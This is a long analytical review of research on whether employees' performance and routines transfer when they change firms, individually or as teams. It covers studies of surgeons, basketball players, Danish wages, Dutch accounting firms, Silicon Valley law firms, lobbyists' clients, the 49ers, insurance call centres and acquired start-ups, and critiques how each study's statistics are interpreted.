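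Their measure was the share of patients who died in hospital, adjusted for how ill the patients had been:

adjusted death rate = (observed death rate ÷ expected death rate) × average death rate in the state

If a surgeon's patients die half as often as their condition would predict, and the state average is 3%, her adjusted mortality rate is 1.5%. One surgeon had an adjusted rate of 0.7% at one hospital and 3.6% at another. Huckman and Pisano chose him as an example because of this wide gap, so he is not typical.

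For the main test, Huckman and Pisano divided each surgeon's operations in the previous quarter into those at the same hospital and those elsewhere. An increase of one standard deviation in operations at the same hospital, or about 18 operations, was associated with a fall of 0.34 percentage points in a patient's risk of dying, almost a fifth of the average predicted risk of 1.8%. An increase of one standard deviation in operations elsewhere, or 10 operations, was associated with a fall of only 0.01 points, which could easily be chance. The results barely changed when they controlled for the recent performance of each surgeon and hospital. This suggests that surgical skill is not entirely general, because if it were, practice would help equally wherever the surgeon got it.

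They also directly tested the difference between the two kinds of practice. A gap that large would arise only about 3% of the time if practice elsewhere were just as useful. The analysts' team result needs this kind of test too, so the surgeons' results are stronger evidence that performance is not fully portable.

Influence, rather than familiarity, could also explain the result, since a surgeon who brings a hospital many patients may be able to demand its best nurses. To check this, Huckman and Pisano added each surgeon's share of the hospital's bypass operations as a measure of influence. Practice at the hospital was still associated with fewer deaths, but the difference between practice there and practice elsewhere became weaker, and could now arise by chance about 13% of the time. Busy surgeons usually also have a large share of their hospital's operations, so it is hard to separate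 the two explanations with these data. Surgeons may also choose to operate more often where they get on with the staff from the first day, in which case the benefit comes more from a good match than from anything they learned together. Huckman and Pisano say they can't distinguish these two possibilities with their data.

The effect is modest across the whole state. If every surgeon who worked at more than one hospital had moved all his operations to his main one, about 1,400 patients a year would have gone to a different hospital and roughly 12 of the 598 deaths a year would have been avoided. That estimate assumes that the surgeons and hospitals are otherwise equally good. In the published version, *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, Huckman and Pisano (2006) apply the findings to freelancers, whose performance people often assume to be portable.

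The main limitation for lift-outs is that a hospital's equipment, procedures and staff all stay behind when the surgeon leaves, so the study measures F and T together. Huckman and Pisano write that the important assets may be particular employees, team structures or operating routines, and leave the question to later research. Familiarity helped the software teams at Wipro, so T is probably part of the combined effect. Measuring how much performance a surgeon keeps by bringing colleagues along would require a study of surgeons who take their nurses with them.

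### Group moves in basketball

*Resetting the Shot Clock* (Saxton, Campbell and Banerjee, 2013), a study of players in the National Basketball Association (NBA), comes closer to that comparison. It distinguishes the part of a player's human capital that depends on location from the part that depends on colleagues, which correspond roughly to F and T. Players who changed clubs did worse afterwards, but the drop was smaller when they moved as part of a group.

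Basketball has some advantages over Wall Street as a setting. Five players on a court depend on one another constantly, and their statistics don't depend on whether clients like them. Clubs can also trade players under contract, usually without their consent, so two friends who play well together can seldom arrange to move as a pair. That removes much of the selection by employees. Selection by employers remains, because managers decide whom to give up and may put a declining star and a promising beginner into the same deal. Players who move together could then differ from those who move alone in ways unrelated to knowing each other.

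Saxton and colleagues also found that players already at the club improved less when a group arrived. The earlier sum includes only the effects on the people who move, but their new colleagues have team-specific capital too. A guard already at the club may know where his old teammates will run, but he has to learn where the new ones will, and he may not get much chance if two newcomers keep passing to each other.

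This changes the value of a lift-out to the receiving firm. As an invented example, suppose five newcomers each keep 15 points of performance because they moved together, for a total gain of 75. If their arrival lowers the performance of each of 25 existing employees by 3 points, the firm has gained nothing, yet the move would look like a success in a study that followed only the newcomers. The harm may also last beyond the first season if existing employees leave. Manroop and colleagues argue that group arrivals make such departures more likely, and they expect the effect to be stronger when the group is large or brings its leader.

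### Wages in Denmark

Stars, surgeons and athletes are unusual workers, but ordinary employees also appear to gain from moving together. *Hiring Molecules, Not Atoms* (Marx and Timmermans, 2017), which found the 5.5% wage premium for joint movers in Denmark, reports that the premium held across a wide range of occupations, including less skilled ones, so it is unlikely to come from a few bidding wars over stars. Marx and Timmermans also tested whether it came from employers paying extra to get one prized worker, from employees referring their friends, or from firms that were hiring aggressively, and concluded that none of these explained it.

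Their use of fixed effects controls for lasting differences in ability, but it requires that nothing else affecting a worker's wage also affects when and where the worker moves. Jinkins and Morin (2017), in *Job-to-Job Transitions, Sorting, and Wage Growth*, tested that assumption for standard wage regressions on Danish data and rejected it. People tend to move when they find a job that suits them unusually well, and such a job may also pay more.

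This would bias the 5.5% figure only if it affected solo and joint movers differently. It may well do so, because one person may leave for a slightly better offer, while a pair leaves only when the offer is good enough for both. Very good offers would then be more common among joint moves, even if working together added nothing.

Former colleagues can also raise each other's wages by passing on information. People often hear about jobs from former colleagues, and Caldwell and Harmon (2019) rely on this in *Outside Options, Bargaining, and Wages*, which uses Danish records. Someone who knows what a rival firm pays can bargain harder. People who move together probably compare offers before signing, so some of the premium may come from knowing what to ask for.

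The premium reflects only what employers expect, as Marx and Timmermans acknowledge by calling it an "anticipated value". *Paying More to Get Less*, a study of an American investment bank's personnel records, hypothesizes that outside hires perform worse at first than people from inside the firm but earn more. If employers can overestimate one outsider, they can presumably overestimate two who arrive together. Testing whether they do would require records of the hires' work.

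## Whether groups of partners carry a firm's routines with them

In *Competitive Implications of Interfirm Mobility*, Wezel, Cattani and Pennings (2006) examined whether partners who go to a competitor take their firm's routines with them, and whether they take more when they go as a group. Researchers who study wages and rankings follow the people who move, but this study followed the firms they left. It covered 676 Dutch accounting firms between 1880 and 1986, of which 518 dissolved.

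Wezel and colleagues focused on partners because partners own and run accounting firms. A partner who audits clients also helps decide whom to hire and which clients to accept, and so might carry higher-order routines as well as operating ones. They counted as a group any two or more partners who left a firm and ended up at the same new one. Such a group may have joined an established firm, as in a lift-out, or founded its own, as in a spin-off.

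### Why a source firm's closure might indicate copying

Wezel and colleagues acknowledge that they did not observe any routines. They infer copying from what happened to the source firm. If a firm survives partly because it does something better than its neighbours, and former partners start doing the same thing nearby, the firm loses that advantage and becomes more likely to close.

Suppose two partners at a firm in Groningen have learned to finish the accounts of dairy cooperatives faster than anyone else in the province. One knows which questions to ask on the first visit, and the other can tell from the answers which figures need checking. If they open an office across the street, their old firm faces a rival that is just as good at the firm's best work. If they open one in Maastricht, at the other end of the country, the firm loses the same two people but gains no new competitor. If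 firms close more often when departing partners set up nearby than when they move far away, losing the partners can't fully explain the difference.

The same three researchers had set out much of this reasoning earlier in *Organizational turnover as endogenous precursor of industry dynamics and organizational dissolution* (Cattani, Pennings and Wezel, 2002), which describes a direct and an indirect way that departures harm a firm. The direct harm is disruption. Nelson and Winter had pointed out that one member's memory may be the only place where a firm keeps some important knowledge, so an unexpected departure can break a routine that everyone else still depends on. The indirect harm is stronger competition, because the leavers take their skills and contacts to a rival. A partner who retires causes only the direct harm. Cattani and colleagues found that a firm's risk of dissolving rose when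 it lost people such as long-term owners, and rose further when the leavers joined a competitor or founded a firm in the same area.

The 2006 article compares groups with individuals, new firms with established ones, and moves within a province with moves out of it. If routines exist between people, a group should be able to reproduce more of them than one person can. Routines should also be easier to reproduce in a new firm than in an established one, where people already have their own ways of working. Copied routines should do the most damage to the firm the partners left when the move is within the province, since accountants and their clients tend to be local.

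### Turning the coefficients into risks

Researchers usually analyse closures with a hazard model. A firm's hazard is the rate at which firms like it, still in business, are closing at that moment. A hazard of 0.04 a year means that roughly 4% of them would close in the next year. The usual form of the model is:

hazard = baseline hazard × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

The baseline depends on something like the firm's age. Each x describes the firm or something that has happened to it, and each b is a coefficient researchers estimate from the data. If b is zero, x doesn't affect the hazard, because exp(0) is 1. If b is positive, the hazard rises as x increases, and if b is negative, it falls.

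For groups that founded a new firm in the same province, Wezel and colleagues report a coefficient of 0.455 on the logarithm of the group's joint experience. Doubling that experience therefore raises the source firm's hazard of closing by about 37%, since 2^0.455 is about 1.37. If a firm had a 4% risk of closing in the year after it lost a group with ten years of joint experience, the risk after losing a group with twenty years would be about 5.5%.

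The exact figure depends on the constant added before taking logs. Most firms lose no group in most years, and zero has no logarithm, so researchers commonly add 1. If that was done here, going from 10 to 20 years of joint experience would raise the hazard by 34%, while going from 2 to 4 years would raise it by only 26%. Losing a group with ten years of joint experience would roughly triple the hazard compared with losing no such group. These are estimated relative risks, so a firm that was very safe to begin with would still be fairly safe.

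### Doubts about the Dutch estimates

Moves to new firms may not be more harmful than moves to established ones. The coefficients are 0.167 for new firms and 0.107 for established ones, so each additional unit of the measure raises the hazard by about 18% and 11% respectively. But the 0.06 gap between the coefficients is smaller than its likely standard error, so the estimates are compatible with the two kinds of move being equally harmful, or even with moves to established firms being worse.

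The coefficient for groups in the article's second model is also hard to make sense of. It is 2.628, so one additional unit would multiply the hazard of dissolution by almost 14. An effect that large should make the model much better at predicting which firms dissolve, but the log likelihood, which rises as a model fits the data better, rose only a little. That could happen if very few firms lost a group, in which case the estimate depends on a handful of closures. There could also be a misprint. The claim that losing a group does more damage than losing individuals needs better support than this coefficient.

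Wezel and colleagues also count mergers as dissolutions, although a merger may be a sign of success. Suppose the senior partners of a thriving firm are negotiating to join a larger one. Two colleagues who dislike the plan leave and open an office nearby, and a year later the merger goes through. In the data, a group has founded a firm in the same province and the source firm has then dissolved. But the planned merger caused the departure, and the transfer of routines did not harm the old firm.

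Partners may also leave because they can see that the firm is failing, since they know about unpaid bills and unhappy clients long before an outsider does. The role of distance is some evidence against this explanation, because people escaping a failing firm could go anywhere, and it isn't obvious why the worst firms should lose partners mainly to new offices in the same province. But this evidence isn't conclusive, because partners in a collapsing firm may hurry to set up nearby to keep their own clients. A study of law firms in California tested for this kind of reverse causation more directly.

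### Silicon Valley law firms and their offspring

Phillips (2002), in *A Genealogical Approach to Organizational Life Chances*, followed both the firms that people left and the firms they founded. He used an annual legal directory to trace 513 Silicon Valley law firms from 1946 to 1996, leaving out lawyers who practised alone. He counted a firm as an offspring if at least one of its founders had worked at another law firm in the valley within the previous three years. Of the 513 firms, 137 (27%) were offspring. Most of the others were founded by lawyers with no recent experience in the valley or were branches of firms based elsewhere.

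Phillips expected founders who had held a higher rank to take more of their old firm's resources and routines with them. A name partner, whose name is part of the firm's name, usually deals with the most important clients and helps set the firm's direction. Regular partners supervise other lawyers and manage daily business, while associates mainly do research and drafting for the partners. Phillips used rank as a proxy for how much a founder could take, and did not measure resources or routines separately.

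When lawyers left to found a new firm, the source firm's hazard of failing rose to about four times what it would otherwise have been. That multiple fell by about 10% a year, to about two and a half after five years and one and a half after ten. Phillips controlled for departures in general, which means leaving to found a competitor did more harm than leaving for other reasons.

The founder's rank mattered too. If one of a firm's four name partners left to found a new firm, the source firm's hazard of failure became nearly five times as high, on top of the effect of losing a name partner for any reason. The multiple fell to about two and a half in a model that also accounted for overlap between the two firms' work. The evidence for regular partners was weaker. For associates, the effect depended on the firm's size, and the smallest firms were less likely to fail after an associate left to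 start a new one. Phillips thinks these small firms and the new firms may have helped each other.

The source firm's hazard rose with the overlap between the two firms' areas of law. It was about one and a half times as high as usual if the offspring practised in no more than a quarter of the source firm's areas, and about seven times as high if it practised in more than half. Competition for the same work therefore seems to explain much of the damage.

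The offspring also had different chances of survival, as this table shows.

| Feature of the new firm | Coefficient | Hazard compared with the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| A founder had been a name partner, compared with an associate | −0.82 | 0.44 times |
| A founder had been a regular partner, compared with an associate | −0.62 | 0.54 times |
| The source firm failed within the three years before the founding | 0.85 | 2.3 times |
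| Founders came from more than one source firm | 0.89 | 2.4 times |

The estimates for regular partners and for founders from several firms are only marginally significant. Offspring overall were 38% less likely to fail in their first six years than new firms whose founders lacked local experience, but Phillips found no clear advantage after that. The higher a founder's rank, the worse the source firm did and the better the new firm did, as one would expect if the founder had taken something valuable from one to the other.

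Phillips called the reverse explanation the "sinking ship" hypothesis. To test it, he used characteristics such as a firm's age, size and growth to predict how likely it was to fail, and checked whether firms with a high predicted risk produced more offspring. The estimated effect was positive but not statistically significant, and its standard error was almost as large as the estimate, so a moderate effect is still possible. The test also relies on information an outsider could find in a directory, so it misses what partners know privately, such as that the firm's largest client is about to leave.

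This test makes the causality problem look less serious, but it doesn't show what the founders took with them. A name partner can bring clients, a reputation, junior colleagues and a way of running a firm, all of which should help the new firm. Phillips has some evidence that founders brought ways of running a firm. Firms founded by former name partners resembled their source firms more than other offspring did, both in the areas of law they practised and in the number of associates per partner. That ratio affects how partners divide up work and how much they supervise, so it is closer to a routine than anything measured in the Dutch study. But a founder who brings the same clients will need similar specialists, and perhaps a similar number of associates.

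Cases where a founder's past did harm are more informative, because clients and reputation should hardly ever hurt a new firm. Founders from several source firms ought to have more contacts than founders from one, yet their firms seemed more likely to fail. If each founder was used to a different way of dividing profits, checking drafts and admitting partners, they had to argue about all of it before they could get to work. Former colleagues have usually reached a truce over these things already. But the evidence comes from only 19 firms, which may have been assembled in a hurry for other reasons.

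The size of the source firm provides similar evidence. Among offspring founded by lower-ranked lawyers, those from a source firm twice as large had a hazard about a third lower. Offspring founded by former name partners did not have this advantage, and their estimated hazard was even slightly higher when the source firm was larger. Name partners from large firms presumably had excellent contacts, so Phillips suggests that they were too attached to procedures that suited a large organization. He thinks it unlikely that large firms had simply pushed out their weaker name partners, since firms seldom wanted to lose a well-known name and could give the lawyer a less demanding title.

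Phillips concluded that founders transfer routines whether or not they are useful. He was more confident that transferred routines affected the new firms than he was that disrupted routines harmed the old firms. He also warned that his results might not apply to large organizations, since none of his firms had more than 500 lawyers.

### New firms, established firms and the size of the team

The Dutch data could not settle whether departures to new firms harm a source firm more than departures to established ones. In *Who leaves, where to, and why worry?*, Campbell, Ganco and colleagues (2012) studied a much larger number of workers, using US Census records on legal services that linked employees to their employers. They compared people who joined another firm with people who started one. Employees with higher earnings were less likely to leave, but those who did leave were more likely to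 start a new firm. In the 2009 working-paper version, they report that departures to new firms hurt the source firm's performance more than moves to established firms did, even after controlling for the employees' observable quality.

That supports the direction of the Dutch estimates, as does Phillips's finding. But copying is only one possible explanation. People who can persuade clients and colleagues to follow them have more reason to start a firm, so new firms may attract the people whose departure would have hurt their old firms most anyway. A comparison that controls for earnings can account for some of this, but not for a private promise from a big client, which may be what made the new firm possible.

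The finding may also limit what we can learn about lift-outs from these studies. The clearest Dutch result, the coefficient of 0.455, concerns groups that founded their own firms. Even if those founders copied almost all of their old routines, a team that joins an established firm may have to give up many of its own.

In *What Do I Take With Me?*, Agarwal, Campbell and colleagues (2016) studied whether the size and shared tenure of a founder's team help explain the founder's effect on the performance of both the new firm and the one the founder left. A founder with a good reputation may do well partly because good colleagues are willing to follow. If so, some of the success credited to the founder's talent comes from the team.

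A related working paper from the U.S. Census Bureau separates the size of the departing team from its experience. Size stands in for what the old firm must give up, since an associate can work at only one firm at a time. Experience stands in for what both firms can use, such as knowledge of how to organize a complicated case, which the old firm keeps if somebody still there has it too. Both size and experience appeared to help the new firm, but size did more harm to the old one than experience did.

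If losing people hurts a source firm more than sharing knowledge with a rival does, a firm's closure in the Dutch study is better evidence of lost people than of copied knowledge. But team size and experience are not very precise proxies. A large team may have taken more clients as well as more staff, and an experienced team may have included people whose knowledge nobody else had.

### Clients who follow the people they know

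Both the Dutch study and Phillips's work lack records of which clients moved. Phillips wrote that an ideal study would track them. *Employee Mobility and Interfirm Relationship Transfer* (Raffiee, 2017) was able to track the clients of federal lobbyists in the United States, because the law requires lobbyists to report their lobbying. The reports list each lobbyist's clients and employer. Raffiee used them to build a database covering 1998 to 2014 and checked whether clients followed lobbyists who changed firms.

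He separated a client's history with the lobbyist from its history with the firm. A trade association, for example, might have hired the same firm for ten years but worked with a particular lobbyist for only the last two. Clients were more likely to follow a lobbyist they had worked with repeatedly, and less likely if they had a long history with the firm. These results held in analyses that accounted for lasting differences among lobbyists, firms and clients.

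Clients also followed a departing lobbyist less often when a team had served them. Raffiee argues that this is because the client knows other people still at the firm and may not be able to tell how much of the good work was due to the person who left. A long history with one lobbyist made clients more likely to follow, but this effect was weaker when a team had served them. Teams helped the firm keep clients most when the members were specialists, since one specialist is less likely to be able to do the whole job alone.

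Raffiee's explanation implies that clients would be more likely to follow if the whole team left. A client would then have few familiar colleagues to stay for, and no reason to worry that the departing lobbyist needed the others, because they would be at the new firm too. This is an inference that Raffiee did not test directly, since his evidence mainly concerns what happens when a lobbyist moves. But it means client loyalty could produce the pattern that Wezel and colleagues attribute to copied routines.

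Client loyalty can explain the other Dutch patterns equally well. Partners with more joint experience have had more time to get to know their clients. A client can easily keep using an accountant who has moved across the street, but may not want one at the other end of the country. A new firm needs clients immediately and may try harder than an established one to bring them along. Cattani and colleagues wrote in 2002 that a client can readily move with a departing professional who stays in the area. In their 2006 article they emphasized replicated routines more, but the contrast between near and distant moves cannot show that routines matter more than clients.

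Both explanations can also be true together. A client may follow a team because its members work unusually well with each other, in which case the client is responding to the team's routines. If the two Groningen partners work as fast at the new firm as they did at the old one, the cooperatives have a good reason to go with them. But a client may equally follow out of habit, or because changing accountants twice is a nuisance.

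Records of where a new firm's business comes from would help tell these explanations apart. If the partners had mainly taken clients, the new firm should do well with people they had served before and no better than other new firms with everyone else. If they had taken useful routines, it should also do well with clients who had never heard of the partners. Nobody has reported that comparison for the Dutch accountants.

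### When the source firm keeps the routine

The result of a professional football game doesn't depend on clients. *The routine may be stable but the advantage is not* (Aime, Johnson and colleagues, 2010) studies the San Francisco 49ers during the 24 years in which the club perfected what became known as the West Coast Offense. This style of attack relies on short, carefully timed passes, so the passer and the receivers have to know what the others will do. The paper analyses 412 games between the 49ers and the rest of the league to see what happened as other clubs hired key people away.

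When a club hired a key employee from the 49ers, the 49ers lost some of their advantage over that club. On its own, this is weak evidence that the club copied a routine. The new employee may instead have told his colleagues what the 49ers were likely to do on third down.

The 49ers also lost some of their advantage over clubs that had not hired their former employees but had increasingly been playing against clubs that had. They lost some, too, when opponents could expect to face such clubs in future. This makes sense if the clubs that hired the former employees had adopted something like the West Coast Offense. Their opponents would get practice at defending against it, and would have more reason to prepare for it if they expected to face it several times in a season. It is much harder to see why those opponents would benefit if the former employees had taken only secrets about the 49ers.

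This is better evidence of copying than the closure of an accounting firm, although it comes from one club with one famous innovation. Defences may also have improved for reasons unrelated to the hires, since every club could watch recordings of the 49ers' games. But the harm depended on which opponents had met, or were going to meet, clubs with former 49ers employees. Aime and colleagues' account explains that pattern more easily than a general improvement across the league does.

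They also concluded that the 49ers' routines were stable when key employees left. The club could still run its offence, but doing so gave it less of an advantage. A source firm may decline because it can no longer do something or because its rivals can now do it as well, and the two causes are easy to confuse. Training replacements for a lost team would help with the first but do little about the second.

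Phillips's law firms were probably harmed by both disruption and copying. The damage was greatest right after the partners left and then faded, which fits a firm that has to find new people and rebuild its routines. It fits copying less well, because a competitor that had learned the firm's methods would still have them ten years later. But the damage was much greater when the new firm practised in the same areas of law, which disruption alone would not explain.

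The source firm's ability to keep a routine may depend on who is left to perform it. *Pre‐Exit Bundling, Turnover of Professionals, and Firm Performance*, a study of the largest law firms in the United States, found that losing professionals did less harm to firms that were more concentrated beforehand in the services they offered, the places they hired from and the cities they worked in. Its proposed explanation is that the remaining lawyers then have enough capacity to do the work and enough tacit knowledge to keep the firm's routines going. For example, ten tax lawyers in one office can probably carry on after three leave, but if the ten are spread over five offices, losing three may leave an office with nobody who knows how its work gets done.

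The football study also complicates the idea that routines transfer best when groups move together. Aime and colleagues studied the loss of key employees, and did not require several of them to move to the same club. A coach who has run an offence for years may know everyone's part well enough to teach it to new players. He can also practise with them for months before the first game, while an accounting partner would have to train new colleagues during real audits. The group may matter less where one person has seen the whole routine and has time to teach it. Hiring only that person could save a firm a great deal of money, provided it can identify them and is willing to wait.

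## How the receiving firm keeps or breaks up an incoming team

A firm that hires a whole team must decide where its members will work, whose procedures they will follow and how much they will work with people outside the team. Those decisions affect whether the firm can use the routines it has paid for and whether the team is still there three years later.

### Four stages of a lift-out

Groysberg and Abrahams (2006) studied more than 40 high-profile moves and interviewed team leaders in several industries and countries for *Lift Outs*. They write that a successful lift-out goes through four stages in order, and that each stage depends on the others.

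During courtship, the hiring company and the team's leader work out whether the move is a good idea, then define their business goals and discuss strategy. Meanwhile, the leader talks to the other members to see how interested they are and to prepare them for the change, so she may be negotiating for people who haven't agreed to go. If she waits too long to ask them, she may promise the new firm a team she can't deliver, but if she asks early, her employer is more likely to find out.

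The leader then has to find her place among the new company's top executives. This gives the team access to them, which Groysberg and Abrahams call the most important factor in a lift-out's success. One plausible reason is that the team needs a new truce with management over matters such as budgets, and a leader who can see the chief executive quickly can negotiate it before the team's habits break down. At Barnes & Thornburg, the leader of the incoming public finance lawyers became a vice chair of her department, which presumably gives her some say in these matters.

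Operational integration means getting the team working. Ideally the team starts with the same or similar clients, vendors and industry standards, so its members can rely on their old operating routines while they learn the new firm's procedures, such as billing. The last stage is cultural integration, in which the members have to rebuild their credibility by proving their value and winning their new colleagues' trust. Those colleagues never saw the work that earned the team its reputation, and they may resent the newcomers' pay if they learn of it.

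When a lift-out fails, the hiring company can lose money, opportunities, credibility and existing employees. Arthur Kirsch's group from Drexel could not rebuild its business at County NatWest, which looks like a failure of operational integration.

Interviews can reveal events that leave no record, such as what a leader told her team before anyone resigned, but they are much less useful for finding out why lift-outs succeed. Executives may make time for a team because it is already bringing in business, in which case access to them is a result of success rather than a cause. A team leader also has a reason to remember her own dealings with senior executives as the turning point, while a junior member who quit after a year might tell a different story. A set of high-profile moves also can't show how often lift-outs fail, because it probably leaves out small teams that joined and broke up quietly.

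Groysberg and Abrahams say the four stages apply regardless of industry, nationality or team size. But the forty moves were spread over several industries and countries, with only a handful of each kind, so this is a pattern in the interviews rather than a tested law. A proper test would record how often each team leader met senior executives in the first few months, before anyone knew how the move had turned out, and compare the teams later.

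### Joining an existing activity or starting a new one

A team's prospects also depend on why the firm hires it. In *Hiring Stars and Their Colleagues*, Groysberg and Lee (2009) returned to the star securities analysts, whose rankings tended to fall after they changed banks, and grouped them by the reason for the hire. Some banks hired a star to strengthen something they already did, which organizational researchers call exploitation, while others wanted the star to start something new, known as exploration.

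Stars who joined an existing activity suffered only a short-term drop in performance. Those hired to start a new one did worse in both the short and long term, but they could preserve some of their performance by moving with a group of colleagues.

The earlier sum of general, firm-specific and team-specific parts helps explain the difference. Suppose a bank that already covers airline shares hires a second airline analyst. Its salespeople know which investors care about airlines, so she gets much of the firm's help at once and can learn the rest. At a bank with no airline business, she has to build that help while doing her own job. If she brings a salesperson and a junior analyst, they can supply part of it.

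On this explanation, though, her colleagues may help mainly by filling empty posts, and a good airline salesperson she had never met might do nearly as well. To show that familiarity matters, researchers would have to compare stars who brought colleagues with stars whose bank hired equally good strangers to work with them. Banks also choose which stars to trust with a new activity, and stars choose whether to accept, so those who took one on may have differed from the other stars from the start.

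Investors reacted badly to both kinds of hire, and more strongly when the star came to start something new. If their reaction was justified, a bank can lose money on a star even if her performance recovers, because it paid too much for her.

Barnes & Thornburg was adding to an existing practice, which seems safer for the newcomers' performance. A firm that does this may also hope that the better of the two groups' routines will spread.

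### When a group adopts a newcomer's routine

In Aimée Kane's laboratory study *Unlocking Knowledge Transfer Potential* (2010), a member of one group moved to another, bringing a production routine (a way of making something). Groups used what the newcomer knew more often when the two groups shared a superordinate identity, a sense of belonging to a larger group that includes them both. Nurses on two wards, for example, share such an identity if they think of themselves mainly as staff of the same hospital rather than as rivals.

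Shared identity mattered more for routines that were less demonstrable, meaning that other people could not easily see their merits. Kane found that such routines were more likely to transfer between groups that shared an identity than between groups that did not. For example, packers can count boxes to check whether a new packing method doubles the number packed in an hour, but they have to take a newcomer's word that fewer boxes will split open in a lorry next month.

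People who identify with a newcomer might copy whatever she does, good or bad. Kane's research page, *knowledge transfer*, describes this as the dominant view among psychologists before her work. She has argued instead that shared identity makes people more mindful of what a newcomer knows. In 2005 she published an experiment with Linda Argote and John Levine that examined both social identity and the quality of the newcomer's knowledge. To tell the two views apart, an experiment has to include some bad routines, because a group that copies blindly would adopt them as often as good ones, while a group that judges what it sees would adopt fewer of them.

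The distinction between obvious and concealed merits matters for higher-order routines. Incumbents, the employees already at the firm, can judge an operating routine for themselves if it produces quick results, but the firm may need a year to see that a team's way of choosing projects is better than its own. Kane's result suggests that such higher-order routines will have trouble spreading where incumbents see the newcomers as outsiders.

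A shared identity may be harder to build after a lift-out than in these experiments, because 35 lawyers who move together can go on thinking of themselves as the people from Ballard Spahr. A lone newcomer has to fit in to have anyone to talk to. Laboratory groups also have little to lose by adopting an outsider's method, whereas in a firm, someone whose method is dropped may be passed over for the next promotion.

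### Old habits in a new firm

The newcomers' routine may also be worse than the one it replaces. Negative transfer happens when people perform worse because they apply something they learned earlier to a situation it does not suit. When a driver moves from France to Britain, her knowledge of French road signs merely stops being useful, but driving on the right out of habit would be negative transfer and could kill her.

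Dokko, Wilk and Rothbard (2008), in *Unpacking Prior Experience*, looked for negative transfer in the call centres of a large American insurer, which they call InsurCo. InsurCo charged high prices and competed on service. One manager described a claims adjuster hired from another insurer. When a customer's appraiser was late, the adjuster gave the customer the appraiser's phone number, but at InsurCo he should have called the appraiser himself and complained. He knew how to handle a claim, but he was following a standard of service he had learned elsewhere.

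Psychologists find that negative transfer is more likely when two situations look alike but require different responses. This complicates the advice to start a team on familiar work. Similar clients and standards help only if the new firm wants the same things from the work. If it wants something different, the team may be slow to notice because so much else is the same.

Dokko and colleagues used two ratings that InsurCo made separately. One assessed competence, averaged over 11 kinds of knowledge and skill on a scale from 1 to 5. The other was the annual performance review, which used a scale from 1 to 6 and determined pay rises. They also used applications and résumés to calculate how many months each person had already worked in the same occupation. Their analysis covered 771 applicants, 197 of whom InsurCo had hired. They included the rejected applicants to correct for the firm's choice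 of whom to hire.

Leaving out the other factors they controlled for, the main results are:

competence = 0.06 × log(months of experience) + …

performance = 0.86 × competence − 0.06 × log(months of experience) + …

Each unit of experience on the logarithmic scale raised performance ratings indirectly by about 0.05 (0.06 × 0.86), because experience raised competence and competence raised performance. But among people with the same competence rating, each unit of experience lowered performance ratings by 0.06, so the two effects almost cancel. If no experience counts as zero on the scale, five years counts as about 4.1, which would add about 0.21 points to a performance rating through competence and subtract about 0.25 points directly. When Dokko and colleagues left competence out of the model, experience had no significant relationship with performance, so an employer looking only at that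 result could miss both effects.

Controlling for the number of previous jobs changed the harm little, so it was not just a sign of people who keep losing jobs. It also did not seem to come from higher expectations of well-paid recruits. Experience in other occupations did not cause the same harm. The harm was smaller for people whose supervisors called them adaptable and for those who felt they fitted InsurCo's culture.

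These checks do not fully rule out another explanation. Consider two adjusters with the same competence rating, one with ten years' experience and one with none. The first needed ten years to reach a level that the second reached almost immediately, so he may be a slower learner, and slower learners may get worse reviews even without bad habits. Experience in other occupations would not produce this pattern, because it teaches little about insurance claims. The managers' stories make the bad-habits explanation more believable, but both may contribute to the size of the effect.

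Dokko and colleagues expected the harm from earlier experience to fade as people settled in at the firm, but found no sign that it did. Their estimates do imply that the contribution of earlier experience to competence falls by more than half between the end of the first year at InsurCo and the end of the fourth, as people learn the same things on the job.

All of this concerns people the firm hired individually. A team could do better or worse. Someone who joins alone spends all day hearing how her new colleagues talk to customers, while five adjusters who arrive and sit together mostly hear each other. But if one of the five works out what the new firm wants, the others may believe her sooner than they would believe a manager.

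### How long the team lasts

A firm that keeps a team's members but puts them on different projects may lose the team's routines within weeks. It will also lose the routines, more slowly, if the members resign. Manroop and colleagues expect people hired together to stay longer and existing employees to leave sooner. They explain both by job embeddedness, the ties and working arrangements that make a person reluctant to leave. New recruits usually have few of these. A group brings some with it, but its arrival disturbs those that had kept existing employees in place. The researchers used records of football coaches and law partners, a survey of American workers in various industries, and interviews with people who had moved with colleagues.

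However, newcomers who are attached mainly to each other may not be attached to the firm. If their leader gets a better offer, the same ties that kept them at the firm could lead them all to leave together. A rival that wants the group also knows it is willing to move, because it has done so before.

The best figures on what happens to incoming teams come from acquisitions. In *Organizational Mismatch*, Kim (2020) used US Census records to follow workers at 3,700 high-tech start-ups acquired between 1990 and 2011. He compared about 230,000 acquired workers with 1.6 million regular hires who joined the same buyers in the same year. In his closest comparisons, he matched people on age, gender and earnings. He left out founders and other early employees, who may have had a say in the sale, and anyone who worked for the buyer for less than two quarters.

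In the first year after the acquisition, 34% of the acquired workers left, compared with 12% of the regular hires. The gap narrowed later, probably because those who disliked the new employer had already gone.

These rates damage a team more than they may seem to. A team of six has 15 pairs of people who know how to work together, and a pair survives only if both members stay. If each person decides independently, a 12% departure rate leaves an average of about 11.6 pairs after a year, and a 34% rate leaves about 6.5. The chance that all six remain is 46% at the lower rate and 8% at the higher one. Departures probably cluster in practice, so more teams would survive whole than if people decided independently, and more would lose several members at once.

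Kim's explanation is that acquired workers did not choose their new employer. To test it, he measured how entrepreneurial each firm was by the share of its departing employees who went on to join young companies. Acquired workers were more likely to leave if their old employer scored higher than the new one. This made almost no difference for regular hires, which makes sense if they knew what the new firm was like when they accepted the job.

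Members of a lifted-out team choose to move, so on Kim's account they should be more like his regular hires. But members differ in how much choice they have. The leader spends months getting to know the new firm during courtship. A junior member may hear about the plan late and go along because she would otherwise be left in an empty department. She is closer to an employee whose start-up has just been sold.

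High earners at the start-ups were especially likely to leave, but only after about two years. Kim suggests they may have been waiting for shares they had been promised. If so, when members of an incoming team stay through the first year, the reason may be their pay agreement rather than loyalty to the firm.

Kim's records do not separate resignations from dismissals, so some departures may have been dismissals by buyers that wanted only a start-up's technology. Such dismissals should have been most common among staff from start-ups with patents, but the gap in departures was no larger for that group. The records also don't include occupations or contracts, so Kim could not tell whether engineers stayed longer than salespeople.

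With practice, companies seemed to get better at keeping people from the start-ups they bought. Each earlier start-up acquisition reduced the extra departures linked to a mismatch by about 0.9 percentage points. Experienced buyers were no better at avoiding mismatched start-ups, so they apparently learned how to treat people after they arrived, which is encouraging for firms that often hire teams.

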